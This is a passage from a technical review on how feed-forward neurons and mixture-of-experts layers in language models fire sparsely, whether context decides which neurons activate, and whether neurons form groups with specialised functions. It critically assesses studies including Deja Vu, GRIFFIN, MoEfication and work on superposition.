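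The predictors were over 99% accurate in the early layers and around 93% accurate in the last ones. These percentages are hard to judge because, if accuracy counts every neuron equally, a predictor that always predicted "off" would be 95% accurate in a layer where 5% of neurons fire. The model's performance is a better guide. With predictors choosing both neurons and attention heads, the average accuracy of OPT-175B across tasks did not fall until overall sparsity passed 75%, with or without worked examples in the prompt. With predictors for the feed-forward layers only, at 85% sparsity, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 10.80, compared with 10.82 for the full model. At 75% sparsity, the system generated text 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the best existing software.

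The tasks mostly had short answers, and later tests were less favourable. In *SVDP*, Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of predictor for a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had adapted to use ReLU gates. Accuracy on easy science questions barely changed (75.4% to 75.2%), but on a set of programming problems it fell from 17.7% to 2.4%. In a model like this, a neuron with a closed gate contributes exactly zero, so skipping only those neurons would not have changed the output. The drop must have come from skipping neurons that fired but that the predictor had missed.

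Serbin and colleagues avoid most of these misses without training a network at all. The gate weights of one layer in this model form a table of 11,008 neurons by 4,096 entries. They approximate the table by the product of two much thinner ones, A and B, so that the stream vector x passes through a bottleneck of only 256 numbers. Neuron i counts as active if

(A·B·x)ᵢ + bᵢ > 0

where bᵢ is an adjustment for that neuron. They choose the adjustments on a few thousand tokens of sample text, so as to keep down the total cost of missed neurons. The cost of a miss is aᵢ²·‖vᵢ‖², the squared length of the vector that the neuron would have added. A neuron with a large effect therefore gets a lenient threshold, and one with a small effect gets a strict one. Finding the active neurons in this way takes about 3% of the multiplications of the full layer. The predictor is deliberately cautious and rules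 out only about half of the neurons. The model then computes the remaining gates exactly and skips every neuron whose gate turns out to be closed, which brings the share skipped to about 90%. On the programming problems this version got the same 17.7% as the full model, and its average over eight benchmarks was 38.8% against 38.9%.

This is good evidence that the firing pattern is predictable, at least in models with ReLU gates. Both kinds of predictor estimate whether a vector points roughly the same way as a neuron's input weights, which requires no information about whether the text is French or program code.

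### Whether the context or the token determines the set

In a test by Liu and colleagues, the token alone, without the rest of the sentence, was not enough to choose which neurons to use. They took the token's original embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, fed it to every block, and recorded which neurons and heads had large outputs. They then ran the model using only those. Accuracy fell even at 50% sparsity, whereas choosing them with predictors that used the current vector at each layer allowed 75% sparsity with no loss of accuracy.

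This contrast is their main evidence that context matters. The conclusion is probably right, but the comparison changes two things at once. By the time a vector reaches layer 50, attention has mixed in information from other tokens, and the earlier layers have also transformed the token's own vector. Liu and colleagues found that the first layer changes the vector's direction more than any other layer does. A set of neurons chosen from the original embedding could therefore be wrong for the later layers even if the text contained only one token. Running each token through the whole model by itself would separate the two effects.

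### Many inputs at once

Companies that serve language models usually process many texts together in a batch. A graphics processor then has to load a neuron's weights if any text in the batch uses that neuron, so the saving depends on the union of the sets. Liu and colleagues measured

union sparsity = 1 − (neurons used by at least one input in the batch / all neurons)

and found that the number of neurons in use grew more slowly than the batch. They took this as a sign that use follows a power law, with some neurons serving many inputs and most serving few, and suggested putting similar inputs into the same batch to save more.

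Slow growth alone is weak evidence for a power law, because even random sets overlap. Suppose every input used a random 5% of the neurons. The expected union for a batch of B inputs would be

1 − 0.95ᴮ

which is 9.75% for two inputs, about 34% for eight and about 81% for 32. This also grows more slowly than the batch. To show that inputs share neurons more than chance would predict, the union would have to stay below this curve.

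Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025), in *Polar Sparsity*, examined larger batches in OPT-66B. The union of active neurons grew with the batch until most of the feed-forward saving was gone, except in the early layers, where a single token activates under 1% of the neurons on average. Voita and colleagues found dead neurons in early layers of the same model, and these never enter the union, however large the batch. Much of the sparsity in these layers therefore probably doesn't depend on context, because the same neurons are idle for nearly every input.

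Attention heads are different because attention is computed separately for each text in a batch, so the model can skip different heads for each text. Shrestha and colleagues therefore got most of their speed-up at large batch sizes from skipping heads. They did not skip any feed-forward neurons in the Llama models, where they expected little benefit.

### Models without ReLU

The savings are also smaller in models with smooth activation functions. When Liu and colleagues applied their method to BLOOM, another very large model, they skipped only 30% of the feed-forward neurons, compared with 85% in OPT-175B. They attributed the difference to the activation function, which is plausible because a smooth function rarely gives exactly zero. But BLOOM and OPT also differ in other ways, including their training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

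Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *First Activations Matter*, report a similar problem with the gated model Llama 2 7B. When Deja Vu chose the neurons, the model's accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from 14.0% to 7.2%. They argue that without ReLU, the importance of a neuron's weights depends on all the preceding tokens, so a predictor trained on other texts picks the wrong neurons. Their mathematical argument for this is not very convincing, because it measures importance by adding up gradients. Gradients describe how training would change the weights, and those do not change while a model generates text.

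### Neurons that stay strong through a text

Dong and colleagues found a way to choose neurons in such models without a trained predictor. They plotted the activations of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, both gated models, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron. The plots showed clear vertical streaks because neurons with relatively strong activations on one token tended to have them on the other tokens of the same text, a pattern the researchers call flocking.

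The pattern appears once the activations of each token are rescaled to a vector of length 1, so that tokens with large activations overall do not dominate. A neuron's score for a text is then

sᵢ = √( Σₜ (aₜᵢ / ‖aₜ‖)² )

where aₜᵢ is neuron i's activation on token t and ‖aₜ‖ is the length of the vector of all the layer's activations on that token. Take three neurons with activations (3, 4, 0) on one token and (0, 10, 0) on the next. Rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the scores are 0.6, about 1.28 and 0.

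Dong and colleagues tested whether different texts have the same strong neurons. They took the top-scoring neurons for each of several Wikipedia samples and compared every pair of sets by Jaccard similarity, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union. In most layers the similarity was low unless the sets were large. Large sets overlap even by chance, since two random sets that each contain half of the neurons have an expected similarity of about 0.33, compared with about 0.05 for two random sets of 10%.

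The GRIFFIN method uses flocking to save time. The full model reads the prompt, each layer keeps the highest-scoring half of its neurons, and the reduced model writes the rest of the text. On many tasks this lowered scores only slightly. For Llama 2 7B, the score on a conversational question-answering task fell from 77.4 to 77.2, but accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 77.7% to 73.2%. The yes-or-no questions and the other multiple-choice tasks are a fairly easy test of the method, because the full model processed everything except the last token of the input.

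Writing summaries is harder, since the reduced model has to produce the whole text. Dong and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the neurons on a set of news articles. The scores below are Rouge-1, which measures word overlap between the model's summary and a reference summary.

| Neurons used to write the summary | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.15 | 26.86 |
| Half, chosen for each article | 24.75 | 25.86 |
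| Half, shared by a batch of 16 articles | 23.75 | 24.37 |
| Half, shared by the whole dataset | 23.28 | 22.48 |
| Half, chosen from the worked example in the prompt | 21.11 | 19.76 |
| Half, chosen by the size of their weights | 9.71 | 1.49 |

Choosing neurons separately for each article works best, as contextual sparsity predicts. But in Llama 2, using the same half of the neurons for the whole dataset scores only 1.5 points lower, so most of the benefit over choosing by weights comes from neurons that are useful across these articles. Adapting to each article matters more in Gemma, where the gap is 3.4 points. All the prompts ask for summaries of news, so the shared neurons might be specific to news, but the model might equally use them for almost any English text. Distinguishing these possibilities would require choosing the neurons on one kind of text and testing them on another.

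### Shuffled and random text

The context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found stay active through a whole passage of French or code, and neurons like these would produce the vertical streaks seen in flocking. But Dong and colleagues also found the streaks in meaningless text, so flocking alone does not show that neurons specialise by kind of input. They gave Gemma 7B a Wikipedia passage, the same passage with its tokens in random order, and a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The streaks appeared in all three and were, they write, "perhaps even more" consistent in the shuffled and random versions.

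The shuffled passage still contains the original words, so neurons for its topic could remain active. The random sequence has no topic, language or style for a neuron to respond to, so some of the persistence must have another source. Dong and colleagues suggest that something in real language makes the activations more varied, and leave the cause to future work. The only evidence is heat maps from one layer, with no measure of how strong the streaks are, and it doesn't rule out that some neurons respond to gibberish as a kind of input. Even so, flocking alone doesn't show that the persistent neurons respond to the subject of the text.

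Ma and colleagues think the source is the preceding tokens. They recorded which neurons each of the first 16 tokens of a news article activated, first with each token on its own and then with all 16 as a sentence. They did the same with four random tokens. This tiny experiment is close to the comparison that would have made Liu and colleagues' test of context cleaner. Within a sequence, the neurons that fired on each token depended on the tokens before it, and the effect was stronger for the random tokens. Ma and colleagues conclude that within a text, this inertia influences firing more than the current token's meaning does.

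Attention could explain both results. It gives every token a mixture of information from the tokens before it, so neighbouring tokens receive partly the same input whether or not the text makes sense. If so, the streaks occur because a text's tokens share a context, which could be something meaningful, such as a topic, or just whichever tokens came earlier. Neither study tested this directly, and it doesn't explain why neurons in trained models fire so sparsely.

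### Long chains of reasoning

Both studies used fairly short stretches of text. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, can produce thousands of tokens for a single question, and a set of neurons chosen from the prompt works badly for outputs that long. In *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning*, Kim, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the important neurons over such outputs.

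They rescaled the activations as Dong and colleagues had done and called a neuron important on a token if its rescaled activation was above 0.05. Since the squares of the rescaled activations add up to 1, fewer than 400 neurons in a layer can pass this threshold on any one token. They then ran the model on ten problems from each of five benchmarks in mathematics and science, and measured what share of the important neurons fired at least twice while the model wrote its answer, and the median number of tokens between firings.

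| Model | Important neurons that fired again | Median gap in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.3% | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 71.9% | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8% | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.7% | 11.8 |

So most of the important neurons stop firing and then fire again, usually within a couple of dozen tokens. A set of neurons chosen at one moment would miss many that the model uses again soon afterwards. Kim and colleagues describe the firing as periodic, but these numbers don't show that. A neuron that fired at random on one token in 30 would also have a median gap of about 21 tokens. Periodic firing would need gaps more regular than random firing produces. Firing twice in thousands of tokens is also a weak test of recurrence, and roughly a quarter of the important neurons failed it.

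There is some evidence that the returning neurons are useful to the model. Kim and colleagues built a system that updates its set of neurons about every 20 tokens, after briefly running the full model. One version retains each neuron's highest score so far, so a neuron that was important earlier can still be selected. The other uses only the new scores at each update. When the system used half of the neurons and processed four problems at a time, retaining earlier scores raised average accuracy from 45.3% to 54.0% in the Qwen-based DeepSeek model and from 25.5% to 34.5% in the Llama-based one. The full models scored 72.7% and 71.3%. Retaining earlier scores might help because important neurons return, as Kim and colleagues believe, or just because scores from a short stretch of text are noisy and the retained scores draw on more tokens.

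The measurements record when a neuron fires again, but not what the model is writing at the time. A neuron that fires every 20 tokens in a proof might respond to equals signs, or to a mixture of things that no one could name. Kim and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues all ranked neurons by the size of their activations or outputs. They did not compare the neurons across labelled languages, topics or types of document, so their results do not show which kind of input any particular neuron responds to.

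## The view that neurons form groups with a shared function

If each input uses its own small set of neurons, some neurons may repeatedly appear in the same sets. On the third view, such neurons form groups, and a group can have a function even if no single member does. To support this view, researchers need to find the groups, show that the neurons in each one respond to related things, and show that damaging a group harms its function more than other functions.

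### Splitting an ordinary layer into experts

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) turned ordinary feed-forward layers into Mixture-of-Experts layers after training. They used T5, a family of ReLU models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on particular tasks. In the 700-million-parameter version, 90% of inputs activated less than 5% of the neurons. If those neurons were concentrated in a few groups, the model could skip the other groups.

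The researchers put 32 neurons in each group, which divides a layer of 4,096 neurons into 128 groups. One way to form the groups is to cluster the neurons by their input weights, since neurons with similar weights should fire on similar inputs. The other is to run the model on training text and score every pair of neurons by how strongly they fire together:

co-activation(n, m) = Σₓ aₙ(x)·aₘ(x), over the inputs x that fire both

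For example, neurons with activations (2, 0, 3) and (1, 4, 2) on three inputs have a score of 2·1 + 3·2 = 8. A partitioning algorithm then divides the layer into equal-sized groups, keeping high-scoring pairs together where possible.

For each input, the model should use the groups with the highest total activation. A small network predicts these totals from the stream vector, much as Deja Vu later did for single neurons. The models kept over 95% of their performance while using 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters. Larger models could skip more neurons. The largest T5 kept nearly 98% of its performance on two of the three main tasks with 10% of its neurons, while the smallest needed 30% to 40%.

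How strongly these numbers support functional groups depends on how they compare with the results for randomly formed groups, which Zhang and colleagues also tested. The table gives the 700-million-parameter model's accuracy when it uses 20% of its neurons.

| Groups | How the model chooses among them | Sentiment | Inference | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full layer) | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
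| Neurons that fire together | True totals | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Random | True totals | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Neurons that fire together | Predicted totals | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Random | Predicted totals | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |

Random groups are almost as good with the true totals. This is a bit surprising, because if 5% of the neurons fired and they were spread at random over the 128 groups, the fullest fifth of the groups would contain fewer than half of them. Presumably accuracy stays high because the groups with the highest totals contain the neurons that fire most strongly. So the main result mostly reflects how few neurons matter for each input, and it would look similar if the neurons had no natural groups. The better evidence for groups is the four-point gap in reading comprehension with predicted totals, which suggests that a group's activity is easier to predict when its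 neurons are related.

The groups also differ in how often the model uses them. On a sentiment task, the smallest T5 used some groups for over 80% of inputs and others for under 10%. Inputs that shared a rare group resembled each other more than they resembled the inputs of other groups, which was not true of the common groups. The researchers conclude that some groups are general and others are input-specific. But they measured resemblance without labelling the inputs, so their result doesn't show what the inputs of a rare group have in common.

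### Whether specialised neurons gather in the same groups

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, by much of the same team, adds the labels. Zhang and colleagues wrote 576 yes-or-no problems, which they call sub-functions. In 529 of them, the task concerns meaning and is to decide which of two senses a word has in a sentence. Another 39 concern knowledge, and the task in each is to judge whether statements about one type of relation are true. The researchers made the false statements by swapping a random person, place or thing into true ones. The last eight are standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether two questions mean the same.

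A neuron's score on a problem is its average precision. Suppose a neuron ranks four sentences by activation, and the first and third in the ranking have the right word sense. Precision is 1/1 at the first correct sentence and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is about 0.83. Since low activation might also be informative, the researchers scored the reversed ranking too and kept the better result. On their scale, 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect.

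For each problem, they called the top 1% of neurons in a layer specialised. Two problems of the same kind shared many more of these neurons than two problems of different kinds, although some neurons did well on both knowledge and tasks. They then used MoEfication to divide each layer of T5 into 16 groups, and counted the specialised neurons in each group, adding up the counts over all problems of one kind. They called a group a functional expert if random placement would produce a count that high less than once in 1,000 tries. They repeated this for Switch Transformer, a model with 16 built-in experts in every second layer. The table shows the percentage of groups that were functional experts.

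| Kind of problem | T5, MoEfication groups | T5, random groups | Switch Transformer, built-in experts | Switch Transformer, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 33.8% | 25.2% | 35.4% | 22.6% |
| Knowledge | 21.4% | 6.1% | 26.0% | 5.2% |
| Tasks | 12.0% | 0.7% | 21.9% | 0.3% |

A quarter of random groups pass the test for meaning, so the threshold of one in 1,000 can't be taken literally. The test treats the 529 problems as independent, but some neurons are in the top 1% for many of them, and each such neuron adds to its group's count many times. Random groups are therefore the right baseline. Compared with them, the result is weak for meaning and much clearer for knowledge and tasks.

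The specialised neurons are also a small minority within their groups. Zhang and colleagues measured their concentration as

concentration = average share of specialised neurons in the group / share in the whole layer

In a layer of 3,200 neurons with 16 groups of 200, the top 1% is 32 neurons, or two per group if they are spread evenly. A group with six of them has three times its even share, so its concentration is 3. The functional experts in T5 averaged 2.0 for meaning, 2.7 for knowledge and 3.3 for tasks, out of a possible 16. A functional expert for tasks thus has only about 3% of its neurons in the top 1% for a typical task.

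The T5 result is also partly a consequence of how the groups were made. MoEfication groups neurons that fire on the same inputs or have similar weights, and neurons that fire on the same inputs tend to score well on the same problems. This objection applies less to Switch Transformer's experts, because neurons were assigned to them before training.

### Whether groups form before neurons

Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000. For each problem, they ranked the neurons in a layer by score, ranked the groups by the average score of their neurons, and measured how closely each ranking matched the one in the next saved copy. The correlation between consecutive copies reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for groups and about 75% for neurons. They conclude that groups take on stable functions before single neurons do.

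Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found a similar difference in newer models with built-in experts. They ranked neurons by the size of what they add to the stream, and experts by the sum over their neurons. The median correlation between the rankings in successive copies of OLMoE was 0.94 for neurons and 0.99 for experts. For OpenMoE, it was 0.84 for neurons and 0.92 for experts. Neuron rankings also kept changing during stretches of training when the router's assignment of tokens to experts barely changed.

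However, an average over many neurons is less noisy than any one of them, so a ranking of groups should look steadier whatever the model learns first. Zhang and colleagues did check random groups, which settled more slowly than the MoEfication groups, but this only partly addresses the problem. Averaging over random neurons removes most of the real differences between groups along with the noise, so their ranking stays noisy. The T5 groups were built from the finished model to contain similar neurons, and averaging over those removes noise but keeps what they have in common. The difference in timing is real, but it could arise even if groups and neurons took on their roles together.

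### What happens when researchers damage a group

For the causal test on T5, Zhang and colleagues used 96 groups per layer and looked only at the last four layers, where the neurons did best on the task problems. They ranked the groups by combined scores on four tasks, then added random noise to every neuron in the top groups. Disrupting the top 10% of groups in these layers, about 3% of all groups in the model, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to the level of random guessing.

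This shows that the groups matter, but it is weak evidence that they specialise. Because the ranking combined four tasks, it favoured groups useful for all of them. Accuracy also fell on five tasks outside the ranking. The researchers took this as a sign that the groups generalise, but accuracy would also fall if they had picked the general experts that MoEfication found, which the model uses for almost everything. To show specialisation, they would have had to rank the groups on one task and compare the loss of accuracy on that task with the loss on the others.

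When more than 6% of neurons were disrupted, disrupting whole groups did more harm than disrupting the same number of individually high-scoring neurons. The researchers infer from this that neurons in a group cooperate. They may be right, but their random control used scattered neurons rather than random whole groups. The noise they used to disrupt neurons is also harsher than ablation, since it can activate neurons that would normally be silent.

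An experiment on Switch Transformer tested one task at a time. It restricted the router in the last four layers to either the functional experts for a task or an equal number of other experts, then trained part of the model on 128 examples. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 74.5% with only the functional experts, 72.8% with only the others, and 73.2% with no restriction. These differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but excluding the functional experts lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The extra training may have let other experts take over, in which case the test would understate how much the original model relied on the functional experts.

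Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Configurable Foundation Models*, came closer to the comparison that is missing for T5. They scored the neurons of two gated models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, for seven abilities, including coding, translation and ethics. For each ability, they set the top 5% of neurons to zero and measured the rise in perplexity on all seven. The rise was generally largest for the matching ability, but removing the knowledge neurons in Llama or the translation neurons in Mistral badly damaged all seven abilities. Xiao and colleagues think this is probably because these sets included neurons that fire for most inputs. They chose each set by its link to an ability and left the search for natural groups to future work, so their results are evidence for specialised neurons and only indirectly for groups.

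### Double dissociation

Neuroscientists have a stricter standard, called double dissociation, for saying that two functions rely on separate parts of the brain. Damage to one part must impair the first function and spare the second, and damage to another part must do the reverse. A single selective effect could occur just because one function is more fragile than the other, and a double dissociation rules this out.

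Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026), in *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, studied a transformer trained on a synthetic task in which the input determines which operation the model has to perform, such as adding numbers up (SUM) or finding the largest (MAX). Attention alone could not do this, and the feed-forward layer was essential. Firing was extremely sparse, and SUM and MAX used separate groups of neurons. Ablating the groups produced a double dissociation, in which the loss of each group mainly impaired its own operation. Other, more general neurons seemed to direct inputs to the specialised groups.

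This is the cleanest evidence that a feed-forward layer can divide into groups with different functions. But the task consists of clearly separate operations, and natural language has no such obvious division for a model to learn. Rahman and colleagues also examined DistilBERT, a small language model trained on real text, and found sparse firing and neurons specialised for nouns and verbs. These findings support selectivity in real models, but the double dissociation comes from the synthetic model.

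Functions can also be separate without belonging to separate neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two unrelated tasks. Their index of dissociation rises with selective damage and falls with collateral damage. Ablating groups of neurons gave an index of 0.59 in networks with a smooth relative of ReLU, but 0.00 in networks with another activation function, tanh. When they first rotated the coordinates and then removed directions instead of neurons, the index for the tanh networks rose to 0.37. It reached 0.47 when they also allowed the coordinates to stretch.

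So a failure to find specialised groups of neurons doesn't show that a network lacks separate functions. Saha and colleagues also separated syntax from meaning in language models. For that test, they checked which sentences were neighbours in each set of directions, rather than damaging the model and measuring its performance. They mostly used vectors from the second-to-last layer, so the result is only weak evidence about feed-forward neurons in particular.

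### What built-in experts respond to

In many current models, the designers divide the feed-forward neurons into experts before training, so nobody has to search for groups. In each layer, the router scores every expert by the dot product of the stream vector with a set of weights, and only the highest-scoring experts process the token. The output is

y = Σₑ gₑ·Eₑ(x)

where Eₑ(x) is the output of expert e, and gₑ is a weight based on its score, which is zero if the router did not choose it.

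Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, studied three models answering exam questions and found a "standing committee", a small set of experts that received most of the routing whatever the subject. These experts dealt with syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts handled subject knowledge. *What Gets Activated* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its "domain" experts respond to specialised words such as "treaty" and "hypertension". Its "driver" experts, which the researchers identified by their causal effect, respond more often to words such as "what" and "because". Both results resemble the mixture of general and input-specific groups in T5.

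Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a simple explanation for these patterns. Since the router's scores are dot products, tokens with similar stream vectors get similar scores and go to similar experts. Tokens with different vectors can also go to the same experts, because the router ignores some differences. The experts for a token therefore depend on what the stream vector represents at that depth. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the router sent "apple" to much the same experts in an everyday sentence as in a passage about code, but the overlap shrank in later layers. This could explain why some studies find experts for tokens and others find experts for contexts.

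They also argue that expert use is hard to interpret. For 30 competition maths problems, they compared the experts that processed most of the tokens in solutions written by different models. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared about 60% of these experts, no more than one model's solutions to two different problems. This is a good argument against inferring an expert's role from a single example. But every text was competition maths, so the comparison doesn't show whether maths and law use different experts. When they compared maths texts with general web text, both the stream vectors and the experts used differed more between the two collections than within them.

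Another of their examples is harder to reconcile with specialisation by subject. The last layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts while reading a difficult exam question as while reading a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The experts used for the two texts differed more once the model began to write its answer. The choice of experts in a late layer may therefore depend more on what the model is about to write than on what it has read. The effect was much weaker or absent in some other models, so it may be specific to how gpt-oss begins its answers.

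Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, think that experts specialise in narrow tasks, and that the choice between subjects and tokens is a false one. They asked a language model to describe every expert in selected layers of three models, based on the 20 texts in which the expert added the longest vectors to the stream. One expert in OLMoE completes chemical names after endings such as "-amine", and another closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Other experts specialise in subjects, including one for patents and legal documents. A second language model then used each description to tell the expert's texts from those of other experts in the layer, with F1 scores mostly above 0.8.

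Like the top-activating examples for single neurons, these texts show experts only at their most active. Herbst and colleagues therefore also wrote new test sentences from the descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE. In most cases the expert was among the eight that most promoted the expected word. Since OLMoE uses only eight of its 64 experts for each token, this mainly shows that the router selected the right expert. That is still a success, because a random expert would be selected only one time in eight. Herbst and colleagues did not remove the experts to test whether the model needed them.

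Their numerical evidence for narrow tasks is less convincing than the descriptions themselves. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words that each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, and they took this as a sign of fine-grained roles. But merging clusters can only hide such differences, so finer clusters should give higher scores for almost any expert.

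Herbst and colleagues also found that single neurons inside experts are better detectors than neurons in ordinary layers. For 58 concepts, they trained probes on every expert and compared the best one with the best probe on an ordinary model's layers. This comparison favours the experts, because each expert's probes saw only tokens that the router had already sent to it, and because the best of a very large number of experts can score well by luck. In the model with the sparsest routing, an average expert would receive only about 300 of the 5,000 tokens for a concept, and a quarter of those were kept for testing.

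### Specialised neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou and colleagues looked for specialisation among the neurons within experts instead. For each neuron i in expert e, they measured how much it adds to the stream over a whole collection of texts:

importance = √( Σₜ (gₑ(t)·aᵢ(t))² ) · ‖vᵢ‖

Here gₑ(t) is the expert's weight for token t, and the other terms are the neuron's activation and the length of its output vector. In six models, the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer were selected for each of nine text collections, which covered chat, maths, medicine, Chinese and code. Two samples from the same collection shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples from different collections shared 15% to 24%. Random sets of the same size would share about 6%.

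Some of this overlap could come from the router, because two maths samples sent to the same experts will share neurons for that reason alone. To check, the researchers calculated how much overlap there would be if each expert contributed the same number of neurons, but picked at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher. The specialised neurons were concentrated in a minority of experts, but not confined to one expert per subject. Of the neurons that made the list for only one collection, 66% to 83% were in 13% to 23% of the experts. The router sent more tokens to these experts when the text came from the matching collection, but they also processed other kinds of text.

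This view fits most of the evidence on built-in experts better than a division by subject does. An expert can contain many neurons for maths and receive more maths than its neighbours, even though much of its input is something else. The view also suggests that the groups engineers build into a model differ somewhat from those that form during training.

The format of a text matters as well as its subject. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended writing tasks in the same subject area or language, the top neurons overlapped by only 35%. They also removed half of the expert neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they kept the neurons that mattered most across 11 kinds of text, the model solved 4% of a set of basic Python problems. When they chose which half to keep using only five kinds of open-ended writing, it solved 66.8%. Which neurons the model can lose therefore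 depends on its task. Format seems to explain part of the difference, but this comparison can't separate neurons for programming from neurons for writing out an answer of any kind.

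## The view that neurons are the wrong unit to read

A neuron that ranks among the most important for maths may also fire on unrelated inputs. Some researchers think this is usual. In their view, the meaningful units in a model are features, such as "this text is in Arabic script", and the model spreads each feature over several neurons, while each neuron helps represent several features. If so, seeing a neuron fire narrows down which features the input might contain but doesn't show exactly which.

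### Why a network would share its neurons

Text contains far more features worth detecting than a layer has neurons, and most of them are rare. Hardly any tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to squeeze many features into fewer dimensions and then reproduce them. They used made-up data, so they knew every feature and controlled how often it occurred. When features were rare, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, which is called superposition.

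Whether this pays off depends on two costs. For a network with no activation function, the error is roughly

error ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ·(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ·(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction that stores feature i and Iᵢ is the feature's importance. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and it shrinks as more of them get a direction of length 1. The second is interference. It grows when directions overlap, because one feature then looks like a little of another. In this simple network, storing extra features never reduces the total error.

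ReLU reduces interference between features whose directions overlap. If only one feature is present, a negative overlap causes no error, because ReLU turns the negative reading into zero. Adding a negative constant before ReLU can turn small positive readings into zero too. Interference then causes errors mainly when features occur together, which rare features seldom do. Many features can also fit with little overlap, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

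### Three features in two neurons

One code that the networks learned stores three features in two neurons. In a simplified version, each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the features are French text, program code and chess notation:

neuron 1 = max(0, French − code + chess)

neuron 2 = max(0, code − French + chess)

The next layer can recover the features like this:

French = max(0, neuron 1 − neuron 2)

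code = max(0, neuron 2 − neuron 1)

chess = max(0, neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1)

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered French, code, chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Code | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Chess | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| French and code | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| French and chess | 2 | 0 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Code and chess | 0 | 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

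The encoding is wrong only when two or more features occur together. If each of the three features occurs independently with probability p, the probability of an error is 3p² − 2p³, which is about 0.03% when p = 1%. Giving the two neurons to French and code alone would get chess wrong every time it occurred, on 1% of inputs. Sharing the neurons causes errors on fewer inputs whenever p is below one half.

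Neither neuron has a single function in this example. Neuron 1 fires for French and for chess, and switching it off makes the next layer fail to detect French and misclassify chess as code. But one can still tell exactly what the layer represents by reading the two neurons together.

In Elhage and colleagues' networks with ten features and five neurons, this code appeared when each feature was present in roughly 20% to 50% of inputs. The three most important features still had their own neurons, and the next three shared the remaining two. When features were present more often than that, every neuron stored one feature. When they were present in 4% of inputs or fewer, each feature used one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

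These networks only had to copy their input, so Elhage and colleagues also trained some to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 neurons. If each neuron handled only one feature, the network would need two neurons per feature and could cover only 20. Every neuron did respond to a single feature when features were present in at least 30% of inputs, but all were highly polysemantic at 0.1%. So superposition can support computation as well as storage, at least in toy networks. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, though the early-layer neuron that fires for both "prime factors" and "International Coven" looks like an example of superposition.

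### Mixed neurons without superposition

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to get neurons that each respond to one kind of thing by making a model fire fewer of them at a time. Many neurons still responded to unrelated things, even when the model could fire only one at once, a limit that rules out superposition.

They explain this with a model with one neuron that is either on or off. The input is one of four equally common kinds, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two kinds of input. This is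 a strong argument against inferring a neuron's function from sparse firing, since it applies even when firing is as sparse as possible.

### The same unit in different datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the text that most activated single units in BERT, using four datasets. The Quora questions that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with dates, and the sentences from novels described people handling objects, such as pulling a document from a briefcase. Each of these datasets alone would have suggested a convincing but different label for the unit.

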